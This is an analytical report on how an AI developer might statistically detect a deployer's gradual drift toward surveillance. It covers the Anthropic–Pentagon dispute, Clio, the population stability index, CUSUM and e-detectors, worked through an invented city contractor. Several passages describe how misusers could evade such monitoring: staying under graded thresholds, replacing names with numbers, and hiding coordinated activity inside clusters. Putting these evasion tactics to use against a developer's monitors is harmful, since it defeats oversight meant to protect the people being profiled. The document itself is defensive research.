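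Anthropic's case on surveillance rested on aggregation, much like the argument in *Maynard*. Amodei's warning about scattered data concerned records that the government can buy without a warrant. He argued that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up. The court record adds a concern about drift. Anthropic believed that using Claude for this work could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", which could happen even if everyone at the Pentagon acted in good faith.

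According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, told CBS News that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He also complained to Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale themselves, then object when the government wants to do it. Thayer (2026) makes a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will be available when the military needs it. This argument has some merit, because a vaguer purpose ban gives more discretion to the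 company that interprets it, and Anthropic is not an elected body.

If both sides opposed mass surveillance, the most likely reason they could not agree to ban it is that they meant different things by the term. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Michael wanted the Pentagon to be free to gather and analyse unclassified commercial data, such as people's location and browsing histories. Existing law leaves room for this. *Carpenter* dealt with records that the police had compelled a phone company to hand over, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a US senator that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant to buy similar data. An analyst could therefore send Claude thousands of individually lawful requests to summarise purchased records, and the two sides would disagree about whether together they amounted to mass surveillance.

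OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon had the same problem. It did not at first explicitly prohibit the collection of Americans' publicly available information, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). After a public backlash, the two sides agreed to add protections, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The newsletter Memorandum quotes the new term as saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and adds that the revision covered commercially purchased data. That closes one gap, but the word "intentionally" may open another, because an agency that slid into surveillance by small steps could argue that it never intended any.

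Anthropic could not have settled the matter through monitoring. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The version of Claude for national-security customers recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic could only ask how Claude was being used, and Michael's memorandum justifying the blacklisting cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about its use in a military operation. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

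The courts have split, partly because they applied different statutes. On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that had decided *Maynard*, upheld a separate exclusion, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The 2–1 majority held that the broader statute required no bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

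On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. The exclusion stands for now. Both cases are about the government's power to blacklist a supplier, so a rehearing is unlikely to decide when the analysis of purchased data becomes mass surveillance.

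### Living with a vague boundary

Kerr's objection is a smaller problem for a developer than for a court. A judge has to decide whether the police carried out a search, and the answer may determine whether the evidence can be used at trial. A developer has milder options than closing an account, and it can use them before it is sure that the requests add up to a prohibited purpose.

This is the main argument for a graded limit. The law professor Christopher Slobogin proposed one for the police in 2012, in response to *Jones*. His draft statute would require probable cause, the standard for a warrant, to track a person in public for more than 48 hours in total. Tracking for between 20 minutes and 48 hours would require only reasonable suspicion, and anything shorter would need little more than a legitimate purpose. The cutoffs are arbitrary, as Kerr would expect, but each matters less than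 a single cutoff would, because crossing it makes a smaller difference to what the police must show.

A developer could do the same with the number of private people on whom a deployer keeps repeated notes. It might send an automatic reminder of the policy at ten people, ask for an explanation at twenty, and pass the account to a human reviewer at forty. A deployer with notes on nineteen people would then be treated almost the same as one with notes on twenty-one. These thresholds don't show where surveillance begins, and they give deliberate abusers several limits to stay under instead of one, much as some bank customers keep their cash deposits below the amount that triggers a report. But a deployer that has drifted might first learn from the reminder that its use has changed.

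The other option is a declared purpose, where the deployer states at the start what it will use the model for, who its users are and who will read the answers. The developer then compares later requests with that statement. The contractor might have written "summarising residents' complaints for the departments that handle them". The week-26 notes are plainly not summaries of complaints, even if it is debatable whether they are surveillance. The contractor could ask to amend the statement, but somebody would then have to decide whether to keep files on protest organisers, a decision nobody makes in the example.

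The EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers a rough model for judging changes of purpose. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Before using it for something else, they generally have to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, how sensitive the data is and how the new use might affect the people concerned. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, so even five notes on people's political activity would weigh against a new use, because the information is sensitive and using it could have serious consequences for them.

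Dishonest deployers will lie when they declare a purpose, and departing from a declared purpose does not necessarily breach the usage policy, even if the developer can measure the departure reliably. Deployers also have an incentive to declare something broad, such as "public-sector analytics", which would cover both the potholes and the protest organisers. The Pentagon wanted the term "all lawful uses", which is so broad that no lawful use could depart from it.

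## What can a developer measure in a deployer's requests?

To check the contractor's work against a declared purpose, the developer has to turn six months of text into numbers. Each request already leaves a usage record, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as a count of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that went in and came out. These records would show if a deployer doubled its volume or began to send much longer documents. But they don't include subject matter, and the contractor sends 2,000 requests a day throughout, so the developer has to classify the text to see what changed.

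### From requests to a weekly figure

The developer first decides whose requests to count together, which might be those of one account, a whole organisation, or a group of accounts that seem to serve the same party. Figures for a small unit are noisy, but a large unit can hide a change in one part of it. If the contractor sent a tenth of the city's requests and the rest stayed at 2%, the contractor's rise from 2% to 12% in requests about named private people would appear as a rise from 2% to 3% for the whole city. Accounts that act together can also distort the figures for a large unit. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which maps how people and businesses use Claude, found that a notable fraction of the activity in Utah was possibly coordinated abuse.

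A single job may also take many requests, and for most deployers the developer knows which account sent a request but not which job it belonged to. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied agents that customers had built on the API. It scored almost a million tool calls individually (a tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message) because the researchers had no reliable way to group requests into sessions. Anthropic can follow whole sessions only in its own products, such as the coding agent Claude Code.

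Sampling also introduces bias. Anthropic notes that agents taking many steps are overrepresented in its sample of tool calls. Suppose the contractor used an agent that needed twenty calls to write a profile and one to summarise a complaint. If profiles made up 2% of its jobs, they would make up 29% of its calls. Either figure is a fair measure, but if the contractor switched to such an agent halfway through, its business would suddenly seem to have changed in a sample of calls, even if its mix of jobs had stayed the same.

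The developer then classifies each sampled request by task, subject and affected person. The contractor's three requests might come out like this:

| Week | Task | Subject | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group and summarise | Road closures | Nobody named |
| 13 | List people and their demands | Marches | Repeat complainants |
| 26 | Write a profile | Political activity | J. Marsh, a private person |

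A model can fill in such a table by answering set questions about each request. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) used this method to measure, for example, how much autonomy people gave Claude and whether they were using it for work. But standard categories are too coarse for detecting a prohibited purpose. The 2025 report sorted business traffic by the tasks in O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and roughly 10% fell under office and administrative work. That category could include both the contractor's summaries and its profiles. The developer needs questions based on its usage policy, such as whether a request names a private person, concerns political activity, or combines several sources about someone.

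Writing questions that a model answers accurately takes testing and revision. For a study of 249,834 Claude conversations, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote 17 sets of categories and scales. They tested each set on ten public conversations, and the model's first answers matched their own only 56% of the time. They then reworded the questions until all the answers matched on those ten conversations. This is weak evidence of accuracy because they had adjusted the questions to fit the test conversations. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right about once in eighteen attempts.

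Finally, the developer counts the sampled requests that show each signal. A daily sample of 200 gives 1,000 requests in a five-day week. At the start, about 20 of these name a private person, although chance could easily make it 12 or 28. The developer divides each week's count by the number of requests sampled and records the share, which gives 26 figures per signal over 26 weeks.

### How Clio works

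Set questions find only what somebody thought to ask about. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had specified. It works in five steps:

1. A small, cheap model answers questions about each conversation. The answers are called facets. Some are simple categories, such as the language, but the main one is a summary of what the user wanted, in at most two sentences and without names.
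2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that serves as a position in space. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the positions into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats until the assignments settle.
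4. A larger model names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest ones from outside, so that the name captures what is distinctive.
5. Clio embeds the names and descriptions and groups neighbouring clusters, about 40 at a time. The model proposes broader categories for each group, merges duplicates and assigns every cluster to the best category. Repeating this arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen headings.

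Analysts can then browse the hierarchy and see how a cluster's makeup has changed over time. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, nearly all of it for the first step. At that rate, the contractor's daily sample of 200 would cost about ten cents.

In the contractor's traffic, Clio might put the week-26 request in a cluster called "write short profiles of local campaigners", which would grow from month to month. If *k*, the number of clusters, is too small, the profiles would instead be grouped under "process residents' complaints". Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they would reveal how much coordinated activity can pass without forming its own cluster. The developer would also have to keep the clusters fixed, since rerunning k-means every month changes their boundaries and makes each cluster's share of requests hard to compare between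 months. The summaries leave out names, so forty notes on J. Marsh look the same as one note on each of forty people. The developer would need a separate record to count repeated notes on one person.

### How accurate is it, and what has it found?

Anthropic staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%, which Tamkin and colleagues attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness when writing and processing such material. Real requests are probably harder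 to sort than either set, because Claude wrote each artificial conversation to fit one topic.

Clio has revealed misuse that was not visible in single conversations. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the usage policy, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Staff also used Clio to find several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed some of this activity.

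All of these cases were deliberate misuse, and the first two stood out because many accounts did the same thing. Drift is a change over time in how a single account uses the model. Tamkin and colleagues did not test whether Clio can detect such a change, and they warn that it is unsuited to finding rare behaviour.

The published studies that followed would not reveal the contractor either, because they describe customers in aggregate. The 2025 report covered business customers on the API, and in June 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling, which suits studying gradual change. To protect privacy, the 2025 report kept only Claude.ai clusters with at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack on this kind of protection, and *Urania* (2025) presents a stronger design. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops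 the minimum sizes and can link results to accounts, so the same method could follow a single deployer.

### Summaries of summaries

Clio's summaries failed most often on long conversations about several topics, leaving out some of the requests. This is a particular problem with agents, which can work for hours and produce records far longer than a chat. Sumers and colleagues therefore summarise in two stages. A model first reduces each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent and any real-world results. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, then fit into a single prompt, and the model writes a report on them. The report breaks down the types of use, assesses possible harms, assigns a severity level, and cites representative interactions for a human to check.

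In a test on computer use, where Claude operates a desktop, reviewers rated 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered. The second-stage reports are harder to assess. Reviewers read a report first and opened the underlying prompts only if the report seemed to indicate a violation. This procedure will catch many false suspicions, but it can easily miss a harmful pattern missing from the report.

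The method is useful for detecting drift because it usually looks at one user in depth. A report on the contractor's 200 sampled requests from one day in week 26 could well mention profiles of protest organisers. But a report on one day can't show change, so the developer would have to compare reports from different months, and their wording may vary even when the use does not. The reports are probably more useful for discovering what to count, which the developer can then track by asking a fixed question about the requests every week.

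### Measuring the distance between two periods

The developer may not know in advance which signal will matter, so it helps to have one number for how far the whole mix of requests has moved. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of loan applicants with an earlier one. If *q* is a category's share in the baseline and *p* is its share now, then

PSI = sum over all categories of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

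The index is zero when the two mixes are identical. A category adds to it whether its share rises or falls. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives an equivalent definition of the index as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how two distributions differ.

The table shows the rest of the contractor's invented traffic, and each request is in only one category. The last column shows a harmless alternative in which the city starts accepting complaints in more languages and nobody writes profiles.

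| Type of request | Week 1 | Week 26, profiles | Week 26, more languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising complaints | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Translating complaints | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Counting complaints for reports | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Anything about a named private person | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| PSI against week 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

In the third column, requests about named people contribute (0.12 − 0.02) × ln(0.12 / 0.02) = 0.18, which is nearly the whole total. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports the usual rule of thumb in credit scoring, which treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything above 0.25 as a substantial change. By that rule, the move into profiling is a small change and the translation service's change is substantial. The index measures only how much the mix of requests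 has changed, so the developer still has to check which category changed and how its own policy applies to that category.

The review also covers criticism that the rule ignores sample size and the number of categories. With four categories and 1,000 sampled requests in each of two weeks, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.006 on average. With 100 requests a week, the average would be about 0.06. At that size, 13% of samples from the contractor's early weeks would contain no request about a named person, which would leave PSI undefined because the formula would divide by zero or take the logarithm of zero. Analysts can avoid this by merging rare categories or adding a small amount to every count, but merging could hide a change in requests about named people.

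Gradual change is particularly hard to see with this index. If the contractor's share rises evenly, the PSI between one week and the next never reaches 0.001, well below what chance produces. The 25 weekly values add up to less than 0.01, although the PSI between the first and last weeks is 0.19. The index grows roughly with the square of the change, so many small steps add up to much less than one large step. The developer therefore has to compare each week with a fixed baseline or use an alarm rule that accumulates small changes.

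### What should the developer compare with?

The PSI of 0.19 compares the contractor's requests with its own earlier ones. The developer needs to keep only the weekly counts to make this comparison, which also allows for deployers whose legitimate work is unusual. But it can't detect a customer that has split up a forbidden task since its first day, and it can't be used for a new customer, which has no earlier requests.

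A developer can also compare a deployer with similar ones. Suppose thirty other firms summarise complaints for cities, and between 1% and 4% of their requests name a private person. The contractor's 12% would then stand out even if it had been 12% from the start. This comparison also largely removes the effect of changes that affect every deployer, such as a new model. Such changes can be large. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, according to Anthropic, and 19% three months later, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A deployer whose use had not changed at all would still have moved relative to that average.

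It is difficult to decide which deployers count as similar. In the 2025 report, the least common 80% of task categories accounted for only 10.5% of business traffic, so a deployer with a specialised job may have few peers. A whole industry can also share a bad habit, as the pilots who skipped flight-control tests did, and comparing its members would not reveal it.

A declared purpose avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on what anyone has done. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* lists deviation from intended use among the things a developer can measure, and gives the example of a clinic that uses a model designed for children on elderly patients. In that case, the patient's age is enough to identify the deviation. For the contractor, a classifier would have to judge whether each request counts as summarising complaints, and the week-13 list of repeat complainants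 could reasonably be judged to count or not. The measured departure in the middle months, when a warning would be most useful, therefore depends heavily on how the developer words the classifier's question.

The three comparisons fail for different reasons, so making all of them is useful. If the contractor's requests have moved away from its past requests and its declared purpose, but its peers' requests have not, a new model or a busy season is unlikely to be the cause.

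### Where the numbers go wrong

Classifier mistakes matter most when the signal is rare. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 3% of the requests that name no private person, and misses 3% of those that do. In the contractor's first week, the measured share is

0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%

instead of 2%, and three in five flagged requests are mistakes. By week 26 the measured share is 14.3%, so a sixfold rise looks like a threefold one. The increase in percentage points survives almost intact, at 9.4 instead of 10. A constant error rate therefore spoils the level much more than the trend.

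This 3% differs from the 3% of conversations that are misplaced in Clio's clusters. If a cluster held 2% of all traffic, its misplaced conversations would make up only 0.06% of traffic, whereas the classifier's false flags make up 2.9%. For a rare signal, an accuracy figure is of little use unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

Error rates also differ between deployers. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged help with CVs and job applications, possibly because these documents contain so much personal information. A recruitment firm might therefore look far worse than the contractor. The developer can correct for false flags if it knows each deployer's rate, but measuring that rate requires checking many requests by hand. In 200 requests that name nobody, a 3% rate would give six false flags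 on average and could easily give three or ten.

A change in the classifier's error rate can look like drift. If a new version raised the rate of false flags from 3% to 5%, the measured share in the first week would jump from 4.9% to 6.8%, the same increase as five weeks of the contractor's real drift. Running both versions on the same requests for a while would show the difference.

A new version of the main model is harder to allow for, because customers may respond by giving it different work. Anthropic's (2026) February 2026 sample coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the release from other changes since the previous sample.

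New product features can change the record of a deployer's requests even when its work stays the same. In the June 2026 data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A deployer that moved its writing from chat to Claude Code would send far fewer instructions for the same articles. If the contractor automated its complaint summaries this way but still wrote its profiles in chat, the profiles would make up a larger share of its prompts even if it wrote no more of them.

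Use also varies with the time of week and year. Personal use rose from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply. If a developer measured an accountancy firm's baseline in May, the firm would appear to change its business every April. Comparing the same weeks in different years would solve this, but the contractor has been a customer for only 26 weeks, and its drift begins in spring, when there are more marches and so more complaints about them.

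Better classifiers can't recover information that the developer never receives. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that customers' agents ordered through Claude took place, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. It also believed that many apparent thefts of data were security tests.

A deployer can remove the signal even by protecting people's privacy. Suppose an employee at the contractor replaces every resident's name with a number before sending a request, and the contractor's software puts the names back into the answers. The measured share of requests about named people would fall to roughly the rate of false flags, while profiles of J. Marsh and the others would keep accumulating in the folder on the city's server.

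## How can statistics detect a slow change?

Suppose the contractor leaves the names in its requests, so the classifier can find them. The developer then gets a daily count of the requests in the sample of 200 that name a private person, and has to decide when the counts justify an alarm. A single day's count is weak evidence of whether the true share has changed. While the share is 2%, the average count is 4, but about one day in nine has 7 or more. If the share doubles, the average rises to 8, but about one day in ten still has 4 or fewer.

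Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. Observations arrive one after another, and the process that generates them may change at some unknown time. A detection rule specifies, after each observation, whether to raise an alarm or continue monitoring.

### Delay and false alarms

Any rule for detecting a change has to trade detection delay against false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to notice in a plot. A rule with a threshold of 2 raised its alarm 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have shortened the delay, but the rule then raised a false alarm at observation 112.

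The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the average number of observations a rule takes to raise an alarm when nothing changes. Detection delay has no single best measure. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) explains that no rule has the shortest average delay for every possible time of change, so researchers often compare rules by their worst-case delay.

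The simplest rule, the Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, looks only at the latest observation. The developer might raise an alarm whenever a day's count reaches 13. With a steady share of 2%, this would cause a false alarm about once in 4,400 days. If the share jumped to 4%, the alarm would take about 17 days on average, because only 6% of days would have a count that high. The rule ignores days with counts of 9 or 10, which together would be strong evidence of a change.

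### CUSUM

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a rule that keeps this evidence, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It gives each observation a score, adds the scores up, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[ f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ) ]), starting from W₀ = 0

Here f₀(xₙ) is the probability of the latest observation if nothing has changed, and f₁(xₙ) is its probability after the change that the developer wants to detect. An observation that is more likely after the change raises the total, and one that is less likely lowers it. The rule raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *b*. Without the reset to zero, a deployer with two quiet years would build up a large negative total, and a real change would first have to cancel it.

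To detect a jump from 2% to 4%, the developer would use these scores:

- A request that names a private person (a hit) adds ln(0.04 / 0.02) = 0.693.
- Any other request (a miss) adds ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.0206.

About 34 misses cancel one hit. An average day before the change has 4 hits and 196 misses, which lowers the total by 1.3 unless the total is already zero. An average day after the change has 8 hits and 192 misses, which raises the total by 1.6, or 0.0079 per request.

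Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that with a threshold of *b* the average run length is at least e^*b*. A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives at most about one false alarm per million classified requests, or one in 5,000 days at 200 a day. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain:

13.8 / 0.0079 ≈ 1,740 requests, or 9 days

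This is about half the delay of the Shewhart chart, with slightly fewer false alarms. The guarantee is also conservative. If the developer updated the total once a day instead of after each request, a threshold of 8.5 would guarantee nearly the same 5,000 days, and the alarm would come in about 6 days.

The average gain after the change, 0.0079, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two shares, which is one of the two terms in the population stability index. The index uses it to compare two periods, while CUSUM accumulates it request by request, so the developer has to store only the running total.

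Page arrived at his rule by intuition, and its theoretical justification came later. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, credits Lorden with the first theory of worst-case delay, in 1971. He considered all rules whose average run length is at least some chosen length. For each rule he took the average delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable time and after the least favourable data. He proved that as the required run length grows, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible approaches one. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for any required run length, a result that *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) restates.

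Both proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the developer knows the distributions before and after the change. Request data satisfy neither assumption well, but the theory still helps show what reduces the delay and what has little effect on it.

Reducing false alarms adds little delay to detection. The guaranteed run length between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Cutting false alarms tenfold requires raising the threshold by 2.3, which delays detection by another 290 requests, or about a day and a half. This helps a developer who monitors thousands of deployers.

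Smaller changes take longer to detect. A jump from 2% to 2.5% would take about 23,000 sampled requests, or 117 days, to detect, even with the scores recalculated for that jump. A jump to 12%, as might happen if a thief used the contractor's key, would trigger the alarm in about a day, even with scores designed for 4%.

Classifier mistakes also delay detection. With the 3% error rates used earlier, a jump from 2% to 4% looks like a jump from 4.9% to 6.8%, and the delay grows from 9 days to 20. The developer could make up for this by classifying more requests. If it ran an accurate classifier on all 2,000 of the contractor's daily requests, it would detect the same jump in about a day, with the same rate of false alarms per day.

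### When the size of the change is unknown

The scores of 0.693 and −0.0206 are right for a jump to 4%, but the developer doesn't know how much the contractor's use will change. With these scores, the total grows on average only if the share exceeds 2.9%. If the share settled at 2.8%, the total would keep falling back to zero, and any alarm would be mostly due to chance.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) removes the need to guess. After each request, the developer considers every possible starting point for the change and every possible new share, and uses the combination that fits best:

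Gₙ = max over *k* and *p* of the sum, from request *k* to request *n*, of ln[ f_p(xᵢ) / f₀(xᵢ) ]

For a yes-or-no signal, GLR scores any recent stretch of requests by multiplying its length by the divergence between its observed share and 2%. A share of 3% scores 2.2 over the last 1,000 requests and 15.5 over the last 7,000. GLR can therefore detect both a large recent jump and a small change that has lasted for months.

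This flexibility has two drawbacks. Searching for the best fit finds more accidental patterns, so the threshold has to be higher to keep the same false-alarm rate. GLR also generally can't be computed as a simple running total, so the developer has to keep the history and search it again after every request. Xie and colleagues describe a common compromise, which is to search only a recent window. The computation is trivial for the contractor's counts, but a short window would again make a small change hard to detect, because detecting it takes a long stretch of data.

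In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) measured how much longer detection takes when the size of the change is unknown. They simulated yes-or-no data whose rate jumped from 50% to 60%, with each rule set to an average run length of 500. A CUSUM set for the new rate had a worst average delay of 91.3 observations. GLR, given only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%, took 123.7, about a third longer. That extra delay is modest for a developer that can't predict what a deployer will do next.

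### E-detectors

CUSUM and GLR both need a precise description of normal use. But the contractor's normal share is unlikely to be exactly 2% every day. It might be 1% in a quiet August and 2% when residents are arguing about a new bus lane. E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, need only a limit that normal use stays under.

They have a gambling interpretation. Imagine a gambler who stakes a fresh dollar on a change before every request and leaves all earlier stakes in play. A hit multiplies every stake by 2, and a miss multiplies it by 0.98. If the chance of a hit is 2%, the average multiplier is

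0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 1

and if the chance is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. So while use stays normal, a dollar is never worth more than a dollar on average, and after *n* requests the gambler has staked *n* dollars and expects to hold at most *n*. The rule raises an alarm when the total reaches $1 million. Since the total cannot on average outgrow the number of requests, the average wait for a false alarm must be at least a million requests.

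The CUSUM scores are the logarithms of the multipliers 2 and 0.98, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying these numbers. CUSUM in effect tracks only the most successful stake, while this e-detector adds all the stakes together. The important difference is that the e-detector's guarantee holds even if the chance of a hit varies from request to request and depends on earlier ones, as long as that chance, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 2%.

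If the size of the change is unknown, the gambler can split each dollar between several sets of multipliers, some suited to small changes and others to large ones. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. The developer could also use an average to watch several signals at once. With five e-detectors, one each for named people, political topics, profiles, combined sources and repeated subjects, any one could trigger the alarm by reaching $5 million on its own. Averaging the five would add about a day to the delay in detecting the jump from 2% to 4%.

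Shin and colleagues tried the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed that before any improvement the team's chance of winning never exceeded 49%, and looked for a rise to at least 51%. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. They also ran the method on the points difference in each game. The version that adds up all the stakes raised its alarm on 10 March 2015, while a CUSUM-style version with the same threshold did not raise one until 6 February 2016. The example shows that the method works on irregular data, but because the improvement was large and famous, it gives little evidence of how the method copes with subtle changes.

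The developer still has to choose the limit. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement too. Its detector compares the data with every distribution that could have produced the whole record without a change, and raises an alarm only when the evidence is strong against all of them. This helps when the developer doesn't know a deployer's normal share. However, the method in its main form assumes that normal use has one constant distribution, so the contractor's quiet August might count as a change. It also cannot detect a change at the very start, because the record then looks the same as one with no change. More sophisticated statistics therefore can't help with a customer that has split up a forbidden task since its first day.

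Saha and Ramdas also give a more practical false-alarm guarantee. With a threshold of A, the probability of a false alarm within *m* observations is at most *m*/A. The contractor's sample contains 52,000 requests in a year of 260 working days, so a threshold of $1 million limits the chance of a false alarm in the first year to at most 5.2%.

### How long does a steady ramp take?

The calculations so far are for sudden jumps, but the contractor's share rises gradually. There is almost nothing to detect on the first day of the rise, and the evidence builds slowly at first, then faster.

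Liang and colleagues studied changes that keep growing. They show that the delay is roughly the time the accumulated divergence takes to reach the threshold, and that no rule with the same false-alarm rate can do much better when false alarms are rare. The calculation for a steady ramp follows from their result. Suppose the daily count rises by *s* standard deviations a day and varies roughly along a normal curve:

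- On day *t*, the count has moved by *st* standard deviations.
- That day adds (*st*)² / 2 to the evidence, on average.
- After *t* days, the evidence adds up to about *s*²*t*³ / 6.

Setting this equal to a threshold *h* gives

delay ≈ cube root of (6*h* / *s*²)

The standard deviation of the contractor's daily count is about 2 requests. A slope of *s* = 0.05 therefore means one extra request every ten days, or a quarter of a percentage point a week. With *h* = 8.5, which again allows about one false alarm in 5,000 days, the delay is

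cube root of (6 × 8.5 / 0.05²) = cube root of 20,400 ≈ 27 days

By then the average count has risen from 4 to about 6.7. The contractor's share climbs faster than this, by about 0.08 standard deviations a day, so the alarm would come after about 20 working days, when the share is around 3.5%. That is week 4 of a 26-week drift, nine weeks before the list of repeat complainants in the invented example and long before the contractor has forty profiles.

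Because of the cube root, the delay is not very sensitive to the slope. Halving the slope to 0.025 lengthens the delay from 27 days to 43, which is less than double, and use has moved 1.1 standard deviations by the time of the alarm instead of 1.4. Slower drift therefore takes longer to detect but is detected after a smaller total change, at least if the baseline is exactly right.

The formula assumes the detector knows the slope in advance. An ordinary CUSUM designed to detect a jump to 4%, with a threshold of 13.8, would take about 38 days on the slower ramp, because its average score is negative until the share passes 2.9%. A GLR that searches over possible slopes should take closer to 27 days.

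Liang and colleagues used such a GLR to look for new waves of COVID-19. They estimated normal case numbers from 20 days in May and June 2021 and started monitoring on 15 June, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000 days. In Wayne County (Michigan), New York City and Hamilton County (Ohio), the statistic stayed near zero, then rose very steeply and crossed the threshold for good around late July. The start of the wave was harder to see in the daily case counts because they varied so much. But evidence of an epidemic accumulates faster than evidence of the contractor's drift, because an epidemic grows roughly exponentially while the contractor's share rises in a straight line. The test also kept its baseline fixed once monitoring began.

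### How a moving baseline hides the ramp

Many monitoring systems keep updating the baseline instead of leaving it fixed, for instance by comparing each day with the average of the previous 14 days. This is useful because deployers launch products, win customers and enter busy seasons, and a baseline from last year would raise alarms about all of these changes.

A moving baseline follows the drift as well. The previous 14 days are between 1 and 14 days old, so their average reflects use as it was 7.5 days ago. On a ramp of 0.05 standard deviations a day, the gap between today's count and the baseline is therefore

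7.5 × 0.05 = 0.375 standard deviations

The contractor's count rises to 0.375 standard deviations above its baseline after two weeks, and then the gap stops growing. It is the same size after a year, however far the contractor's use has moved from where it began.

A gap this small is almost invisible in daily counts. Suppose the developer raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. With no drift, chance alone would trigger the alarm about once in 740 days. With the ramp, the alarm would go off about once in 230 days, and whoever investigated would find a single high count next to two weeks of slightly lower ones.

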